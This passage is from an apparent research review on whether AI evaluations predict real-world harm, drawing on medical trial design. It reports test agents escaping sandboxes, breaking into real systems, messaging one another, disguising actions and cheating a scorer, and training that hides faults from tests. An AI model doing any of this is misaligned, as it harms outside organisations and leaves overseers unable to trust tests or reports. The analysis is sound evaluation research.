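AI developers worry that their models could help untrained people make biological weapons, and until recently most of the evidence came from written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. Such a score suggests a higher risk of outbreaks only if a novice with the model's help could do in a laboratory what the model can do on paper, and if more capable novices would mean more outbreaks.

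Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the first inference in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked without instruction on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

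Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished all three. The ratio of success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. With only nine successes, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

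Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the study, using a statistical method that allows for differences in the participants' skill and the tasks' difficulty. They estimated that access to models multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These findings suggest modest help. But the researchers added the pooled analysis because so few people had finished, so it needs confirmation in a new trial.

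A result like this does not rule out that the models helped. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect they could tolerate and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. The paper gives a fivefold increase in performance as an example of an effect that a trial must be able to detect. The laboratory trial would have passed with a fivefold limit but failed with a twofold one. It is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not increase novices' performance fivefold, though they could still have doubled it.

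Models from the same period helped novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems. On a virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The success rate rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still above the top of the laboratory interval.

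The written result has weaknesses too. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. In one long virology task, people with models scored slightly lower than those without (53% against 58%), possibly because everyone had received the key research paper and didn't need help finding it. The two studies also used different tasks and people, so comparing them is not a strict test of Prentice's condition. Even so, written scores look like a poor surrogate for laboratory success, since access to a model raised written scores a great deal but laboratory success little, if at all.

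### Why the novices failed, and what newer models might change

One explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice was also to blame. Better models could therefore make more difference than they would if manual skill were the only obstacle.

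A later analysis covered a stage of the DNA task in which participants had to choose materials, a problem that a model could in principle solve from the information supplied. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the practical work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical work could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied.

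Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Scores have also risen. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published by Hindustan Times in May 2026, put the latest models' unaided scores on the virology test at 55 to 61%. A null result from mid-2025 therefore gives little reassurance about later models. But the evidence that later models are more dangerous is again based on what the models write, which in 2025 poorly predicted what novices achieved.

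A more recent trial did not resolve the question. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing open model. Reflection wrote that it could conclude only that neither model gives novices material help, because the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Those limitations leave the size of the effect uncertain, so they do not support that conclusion. The trial also could not measure help beyond the internet, because both groups used a model. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, although Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

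### From a novice's success to an outbreak

Even a precise laboratory result would not test the second inference. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's result and estimate the risk of a major outbreak. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% of the model group did.

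The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Among those who answered again after learning the result, it fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters thus associated a fivefold effect on the surrogate with a little more than twice the chance of such an outbreak.

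That conversion rate is a matter of opinion, and the middle half of the forecasters' first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Medical researchers can check a surrogate against the deaths that follow, but there has been no outbreak of this kind to check the forecasters' figures against. The trial also covered only one route to harm. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials, one of whom warned that finding no help on one route does not rule out help on others.

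### Models alone and people using them

Medical advice is easier to study because volunteers can safely use a chatbot for it. Bean and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered study with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in that study identified the right condition 95% of the time on their own. People who used a model got it right 34% of the time, no better than people without one.

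Raman and colleagues divide the 61-point gap into three parts. They attribute 12 points to wording, since patients may describe a problem less completely than the doctors who wrote the test questions, 19 to the switch from a single question to a conversation, and the remaining 30 to what people did with the advice. On these figures, accuracy would fall from 95% to 83% with patients' own wording and to 64% in conversation, and people would then fail to adopt almost half of the correct answers.

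Test designers could recover much of the first two losses by using real patients' messages and longer conversations. Measuring the third requires human participants. Even then, naming a condition in a scenario is a surrogate for getting the right treatment in time, so the study does not measure how many patients a chatbot would harm or help.

As in the laboratory trial, models that scored well on tests gave people no clear advantage. But an inflated medical score makes a product look safer than it is, while an inflated virology score makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The gap between a model's score and the help it gives people could also narrow without any change in the model. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected that a complete novice might get little from AI today but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it.

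### Using a few trials to check many tests

Such a trial is too slow to run before every release. METR estimates that the laboratory study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and participants in the model group could switch to them, so the result applies to a changing set of models.

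METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies can give to every model. If a trial showed that a model was riskier than its scores had indicated, the company could tighten its safeguards. As METR recognises, this works only when a release is reversible, and a company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula for the models released between trials. Let *U* be people's performance with a model divided by their performance without it, and let *B*₁ to *B*ₙ be the model's scores on *n* benchmarks. Researchers would use past trials to estimate the weights in

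*U* = *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*B*ₙ,

then predict *U* for a new model from its scores alone. The difficulty is the number of trials. If each one yielded a single value of *U*, two a year would provide ten data points in five years, enough to estimate perhaps one or two weights, and the oldest points would describe models that few people still used. Trials that gave different models to separate groups would supply more points, but each group would need enough participants of its own.

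They also propose checking whether a safe task predicts performance on similar tasks before using it in place of a dangerous one. The safe task should, for example, explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on the others. Prentice wanted the surrogate to account for the whole effect. A task that barely met the 25% threshold could miss most of what matters, and researchers would still have to assume that the relationship held for the dangerous task, which they cannot run.

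### Could a trial test the evaluation itself?

These studies all randomise access to a model, whereas a phase 5 trial would randomise the use of an evaluation. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the effect of acting on a system's scores also depends on how people and institutions respond.

Researchers could randomise at several levels:

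| What researchers randomise | Possible trial | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Half get the version that the evaluation favoured, half the version that staff would otherwise have chosen | Tests only one choice between two versions |
| Hospitals or companies | Half use the evaluation to decide which AI product to adopt | Needs many sites, because results within a site are related |
| Products or updates | Half must pass the evaluation before release | Few companies release enough of them |
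| Release dates | Regions receive the evaluated version at different times, in random order | The comparison ends once every region has it |

The first design is the easiest to run with many users. A trial with millions of them could show precisely which of two versions caused less harm, but it would still test only one decision, and the evaluation might have led to the better choice by chance. To claim that using the evaluation generally reduces harm, researchers need to test many decisions, just as they need to test many models to claim that it works on models in general.

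One expert in Paskov and colleagues' study pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway, so academics could learn from the differences in timing at little extra cost. An ordinary staged release lets researchers compare people who have a new model with people who do not, which measures the effect of the model. To measure the effect of the evaluation, companies would have to use its result to decide which version some groups receive.

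The harm must also be common enough for a trial to record enough cases. Suppose it occurs once in a million conversations and using the evaluation would prevent a fifth of cases. Researchers would need about 720 million conversations, split equally between the two groups, to meet the 650-event standard for screening trials. At a million conversations a day, the trial would take almost two years. If the harm occurred once in 10,000 conversations, the trial would take about a week.

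Someone would also have to find those 650 events. An AI judge that wrongly flagged one safe conversation in 10,000 would raise about 72,000 false alarms, and people would have to sort the real cases from the rest. Using the evaluation under test as the judge would be worse, because the final count would also leave out any harm it missed before release.

An evaluation can reduce harm only when it changes a decision, which dilutes its effect on total harm. Suppose it flags a tenth of a company's updates, each flagged update causes twice as much harm as an unflagged one, and fixing the flagged updates halves their harm. Total harm then falls by only 9%, and a trial would need about 3,500 harmful events to detect the difference. If researchers randomised only the flagged updates, fixing half and releasing the rest unchanged, they would be looking for a 50% reduction and would need fewer than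 70 events.

That design is ethical only if it is acceptable to release the updates unfixed. A company could not ethically leave chest-pain warnings out of clinical notes knowingly for a trial, but it could randomise its response to minor faults, or to flags when experts disagree about their importance, as the three urologists did.

No comparable design exists for the decision to release a leading model. A company that withholds a model after a bad test result cannot observe what would have happened if it had released it. Randomising users would not solve the problem for the worst harms, because an epidemic started by someone in one group would spread to the other.

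## Observing deployed systems: forecasts checked against use, and incidents

Researchers cannot randomise the release of a leading model, but they can record what a released model does and compare it with what the tests predicted. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Developers hold records that could be used to measure this gap, and cancer researchers have a study design for using such records without bias.

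### Specimens stored before the outcome

If researchers compare blood from women who already have ovarian cancer with blood from healthy volunteers, any difference may have a cause other than the cancer. The patients may be older or under treatment, or the hospital may have stored their blood at a different temperature. A technician who knows which tubes came from patients may also read an unclear result as positive.

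Biomarker researchers avoid these problems with a strict form of the phase 3 study, in which they store blood before anyone knows who will fall ill. They call it PRoBE, for prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation. They enrol people from the population the test is for, store everyone's blood the same way, and decide in advance which test to evaluate and how accurate it must be. For ovarian cancer, they might require it to detect at least 20% of cancers a year before diagnosis while flagging no more than 2% of healthy women. Once doctors have recorded who developed the disease, the researchers choose cases and controls at random from the same group. The laboratory then tests their blood without knowing which is which.

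When researchers match each control to a case, for example by age, the controls no longer represent healthy people in general. The share of them who test positive is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a screening programme would raise.

AI developers already store two kinds of specimen, the weights of old models and the logs of their use. Researchers can run an archived model on tests devised after its weights were saved, which it cannot have trained on. Logs record what a model did before anyone knew whether harm would follow. A researcher could take 50 coding sessions that ended with a deleted database and 500 random sessions that did not, cut each log off before any damage, and check whether a new test distinguishes the two groups.

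### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has used stored conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
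2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions checks every reply for each listed behaviour. The share of replies showing the behaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to look up a train time. The researchers give GPT-5.4 the same conversation, and the grader checks whether GPT-5.4's reply misstates what the search tool returned. Separate measurements in the same paper suggest that the model has few clues that it is being tested, because the conversation is real.

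The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

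Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore blind, as in PRoBE, but the researchers did not complete them before release. They applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

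They compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One was an older set of tests that covered nine of the 20 behaviours and was made from real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

### How the forecasts turned out

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases that the older tests also covered, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the older tests in seven (54%). The two methods disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, the simulation would be right in all five about 3% of the time.

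Three of the five disagreements concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the older prompts. The older tests therefore predicted no direction of change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the older tests in seven. Developers also cannot know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the older tests in 16.

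Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across the 20 behaviours and three releases. But almost any sensible forecast would score well on this measure, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

A few behaviours show how the simulation could be both better and worse than assuming no change. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

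| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

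The simulation correctly predicted that misstatements about tools would triple. It predicted that the browser trick, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Overall, the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and for three of the other nine.

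It predicted rates better than the older tests did for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

To find the source of the largest errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in use, but this one often did not. The errors therefore came mainly from differences between the software that generated the replies and the software behind ChatGPT, rather than from a change in what users asked. With an exact copy of ChatGPT's set-up, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed the mismatch.

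For the typical behaviour, rates varied more while one model was in use than they did from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the products. Researchers who measured only one fortnight in a validation study could mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. A behaviour that occurred in three of every 100,000 replies should have appeared about 20 times in the sample, and the researchers assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared ten times. Their evidence is one fairly common behaviour, the browser trick, which the audit found when they simulated the earlier release of GPT-5.1. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The rule of three describes the same limit.

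### Who can check the forecasts

OpenAI's researchers designed the method, chose the behaviours and graded their own company's models on conversations that outsiders cannot read. They did register the forecasts publicly and disclose two mistakes whose correction weakened their results. But three successive releases from one model family are a small sample, and other companies would have to test the method on their own models.

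The study also depends on the accuracy of its graders. If a grader misses half of all invented facts both before and after the release, the forecast can still look accurate. OpenAI had checked the graders in earlier work, but a match between predicted and actual rates adds no evidence that the grades are right.

Outsiders can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had each new model continue 100,000 of them. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would show more of a behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful to an auditor with no better data, although ChatGPT conversations may be a worse guide to how people use another company's product.

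Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other systems. If researchers let an untested agent act on live systems, it could cause the harm they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the systems' responses, using the original log and a copy of the code. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge built on GPT-5.4, shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real, picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since included a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in its safety assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

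### Agents that reached real systems during tests

In July 2026, two companies disclosed that agents had reached live systems during tests. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses for customers when running ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to be isolated got onto the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they then broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

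OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days, and could redact non-public information from what they published. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found ways to exchange messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

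OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another, and by the end of the month one of OpenAI's teams had seen this and some unauthorised internet access. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on duty advised that it did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), concluded that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

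These warnings came from staff and security tools. ExploitGym was measuring the models' hacking skill, and OpenAI created an evaluation of their tendency to break into outside systems only after the incident. OpenAI's early experiments with that evaluation showed that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get, so the July attack is a poor guide to how often the same models would do this in ordinary use.

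OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 stored test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest break-in was in April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open.

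The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped when it realised the targets were real. Each model faced a different scenario, so this was not a controlled comparison, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic could run a controlled comparison by testing all three models many times on each scenario in a properly sealed environment.

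### Whether the incidents allow a retrospective study

After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of stored runs for earlier warning signs. It found that the research model's predecessors had probed for ways around their restrictions increasingly often during one stage of training. This resembles the rise in PSA levels years before a prostate cancer diagnosis. But the search was not blind, because OpenAI had tuned its monitors with hindsight to find such behaviour. Judging whether the rise was a useful warning requires the same measurements from models that never caused an incident.

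OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Judging how useful that alert would have been requires knowing how often the same monitors flag harmless runs.

One of OpenAI's findings does have a proper comparison group. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI could calculate this because it had the full list of tasks, including those that no agent mentioned.

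METR's collection of about 1,300 transcripts is less suitable, because OpenAI had selected them for signs of the break-in or of contact with other agents. If there were 20,000 agents in all, and a monitor flagged 90% of the 700 attackers and 2% of the other 19,300 agents, about 62% of its alarms would be correct. If it flagged half of the non-attackers instead, only about 6% would be correct. The attackers' transcripts would be the same in both cases, so studying them alone wouldn't reveal how often the monitor raises false alarms.

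A PRoBE-style study would take a random sample of all the agents that OpenAI launched and give the monitor only the part of each log that came before the attack. It could report separately on the 500 or so agents that joined the messaging but not the attack, just as cancer researchers report separately on people with benign disease. The 700 attackers would still be more like patients in a single outbreak than 700 independent cases, because they shared plans and persuaded one another to continue.

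Anthropic's archive comes closer to the medical design because it has 141,000 comparison runs from before anyone knew the outcome, but it has only six cases. If those cases were independent and a new test flagged all six, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity would be 61%. Four of them involved the same model in the same scenario, and counting those four as one case lowers the bound to 37%.

For claims about models in general, the incidents provide five cases from two developers. The comparison group would need to be models that had the same opportunity to cause harm but did not cause any. A model may have a clean record only because it never had an open connection to the internet.

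Such a study would also need unaltered transcripts, and these may have been altered. METR found that about 7% of them contained actions that the agents had disguised, apparently as small experiments in deceiving the scorer. METR had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and the copies made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. Researchers would also need to run the models again, but OpenAI has deactivated the research model (Fortune, 2026) and, according to METR, encrypted it and restricted access to it.

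More incidents may become available for validating evaluations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside experts run the models involved. A register used for validation would also have to include models that caused no incident, along with test results recorded before anyone knew which models would cause one. It should count escapes and faked results separately, because a test that predicts one may not predict the other.

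### Only the models that pass go into use

Doctors in a cancer screening programme investigate only the positives, so they can count the false alarms but not the missed cancers. AI developers have the opposite problem, because they release the models that pass and alter or withhold the ones that fail. Users may discover faults that the tests missed, but nobody finds out how many of the failed models would have been harmless.

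Suppose an industry tests 100 models, withholds the 20 that fail and releases the 80 that pass. Four of the released models turn out to be harmful, so people can see that 5% of the passes were wrong. But the test's accuracy also depends on how many of the 20 withheld models would have been harmful if released.

| Truly harmful models among the 20 withheld | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
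| 16 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| 4 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 76 of 92 (83%) |

A recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Shelving it may have prevented serious harm, or the tests may have given a false alarm and needlessly delayed a useful product. The decision was reasonable either way, because OpenAI could not wait for harm to occur to find out whether the tests were right, but it leaves no record of use to check them against.

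Altering a model has a similar effect. OpenAI paused some of the training for GPT-6 Astra after the July incident and strengthened its protections before release. Fortune reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the company's threshold for critical hacking ability, and that OpenAI would therefore limit access. If no serious attack follows, the test may have overstated the danger or the limits may have worked, and records of Astra's use cannot show which explanation is right.

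Existing tests also restrict what researchers can learn about new ones. PSA screening is so common in the United States that researchers there can study what a new prostate marker adds to PSA, but not how it would perform alone. Likewise, every model a developer releases has passed the developer's existing evaluations or received extra safeguards because of them. A new evaluation that works well on these models might work much better or worse on unfiltered ones.

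An unknown false-alarm rate makes warnings harder to act on. Staff who receive an alert like the one on 27 June have to decide whether to stop an expensive run without knowing much about how often such alerts turn out to be harmless. A company under commercial pressure can dismiss a failed test as a false alarm, because no one has the data to refute it.

Developers could collect some of these data without releasing a model that failed. They could have it continue stored conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, and count how often the feared behaviour appears. They could also give a random sample of failed models, mixed with some that passed, to investigators who do not know which are which. Similarly, women with suspicious breast lesions all have a biopsy whatever a new blood test shows, so researchers can count both the test's misses and its false alarms. A company can investigate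 a withheld model for months without exposing users to it, but it would need better isolation than OpenAI had in July, when most of the attackers ran on a model the company had never intended to release.

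## Training pressure: when the test shapes the model it measures

A developer whose model fails a test usually changes the model and tests it again. Doctors also repeat tests after treatment, but a drug that lowers blood pressure does not make the cuff less accurate. Retraining a model can make a test less accurate, because the new version may still have the fault but have learned to pass the test.

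### Four routes from the test to the model

A test can shape a model, or the model's behaviour during the test, in four ways:

- Test content gets into the training data. Developers collect training text from the web, where researchers publish many benchmarks, so a model may have met the questions or answers before.
- The model trains on similar tasks. It practises the same kind of question, as a pupil works through past papers, without seeing the questions in the test.
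- The developer chooses versions by their scores. The test then affects which model people use, even if no version trained on it.
- The model has evaluation awareness. It recognises that someone is testing it, and may behave differently than it would in use.

Training can make evaluation awareness more harmful by rewarding a model that behaves well only where its graders can see. In the car industry, a defeat device is software that detects an emissions test and reduces the car's emissions until the test ends. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that training pressure alone can produce something similar in an AI model.

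All four routes can lead to the problem described by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Writers on AI safety usually distinguish four variants, and a hospital that rates AI scribes by the length of their notes, because longer notes tend to be more complete, could run into all of them. First, the scribe with the longest notes may owe part of its lead to unusually talkative patients that week. Second, at the extreme, a 20-page note is worse than a two-page one because nobody will find the warning in it. Third, padding a note makes it longer without making it more complete. Fourth, a supplier who learns of the rule may pad its notes to win the contract.

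### Cure or concealment

Suppose 10% of models have a fault, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. The pass rate is 87.5%, and 2.3% of the models that pass are faulty.

The developer then changes its training to make more models pass. The new training might remove most of the faults, or it might leave every fault in place and teach the models to hide them from the test.

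| | Models with the fault | Sensitivity of the test | Models that pass | Faulty share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 80% | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Training removes most faults | 2% | 80% | 93.5% | 0.4% |
| Training hides the faults | 10% | 20% | 93.5% | 8.6% |

The pass rate rises to 93.5% either way. In one case a model that passes is about five times less likely to be faulty than before, and in the other it is almost four times more likely. If *f* is the share of faulty models, then

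pass rate = *f* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *f*) × specificity.

Training can change *f* and the test's sensitivity, and a single pass rate is not enough to determine both. A sensitivity estimate from an earlier validation study does not help if training has since changed the sensitivity.

Even without any concealment, a pass rate means little unless the test's sensitivity is known. *Calibrating alignment evals* compares a 97% pass rate on two tests, one with 60% sensitivity and one with 99%. If neither test raises false alarms, the result at 60% sensitivity implies that 5% of cases are faulty and that the test missed faults in 2% of all cases. At 99% sensitivity, it missed faults in only 0.03%.

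A measurement not used in training can help show whether training fixed a problem or only hid it. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe two studies that trained medical models on an AI judge's scores and then checked the results another way. In the first, judges using the scoring criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without those criteria rated its answers as less factually correct. In the second, the model could delay the most important instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and recover the lost points by adding other advice. After training, its answers did worse than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. Neither study measured harm to patients, but both found that training could raise scores while making the answers worse.

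Changing a model's instructions can have the same effect without retraining. In the study of evidence-sufficiency prompting mentioned at the start, a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to the main AI judge, but by 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. It also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Someone who looked only at the main judge's safety score would have seen a large improvement and missed both the second judge's smaller estimate and the loss of correct diagnoses.

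A test's known weaknesses suggest where training is likely to hide a model's faults. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which eight designs of AI judge were good at detecting added or altered facts in clinical notes, but did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. An AI scribe trained on their verdicts could therefore learn to write notes with fewer invented facts and more omissions.

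### Test questions in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that AI companies adopted as a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the unfixed code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had created the set, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests were flawed, and the models had been trained on some of the problems.

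To look for flawed tests, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those in the description. One description mentioned a single bug, but programmers had fixed three at once and the tests checked all three. The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

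OpenAI audited only the problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. A model that could not guess the unstated requirements would score no more than about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement.

OpenAI noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a setting that its description did not ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly when the software's developers had introduced that setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem in 15-turn conversations. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check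 that it had not revealed too much in the worst cases of contamination.

Flawed tests lower a capable model's score, and contamination raises the score of a model that can reproduce answers from its training data. Together they can also distort comparisons between models, because a model trained on the original fix has information about the unstated requirements. OpenAI found evidence that such models were more likely to succeed, so a higher score could reflect more skill or more exposure. Nobody can correct the old scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many of the problems each model had been trained on. Rewriting the tests would not remove the contamination, and the tests for new problems could have the same mistakes.

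Developers try to prevent contamination by searching their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks that are the same in substance. A search for identical text alone misses paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. A team that builds on another company's model can search only the data it adds itself, not the data the original model was trained on.

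### Practice on similar tasks

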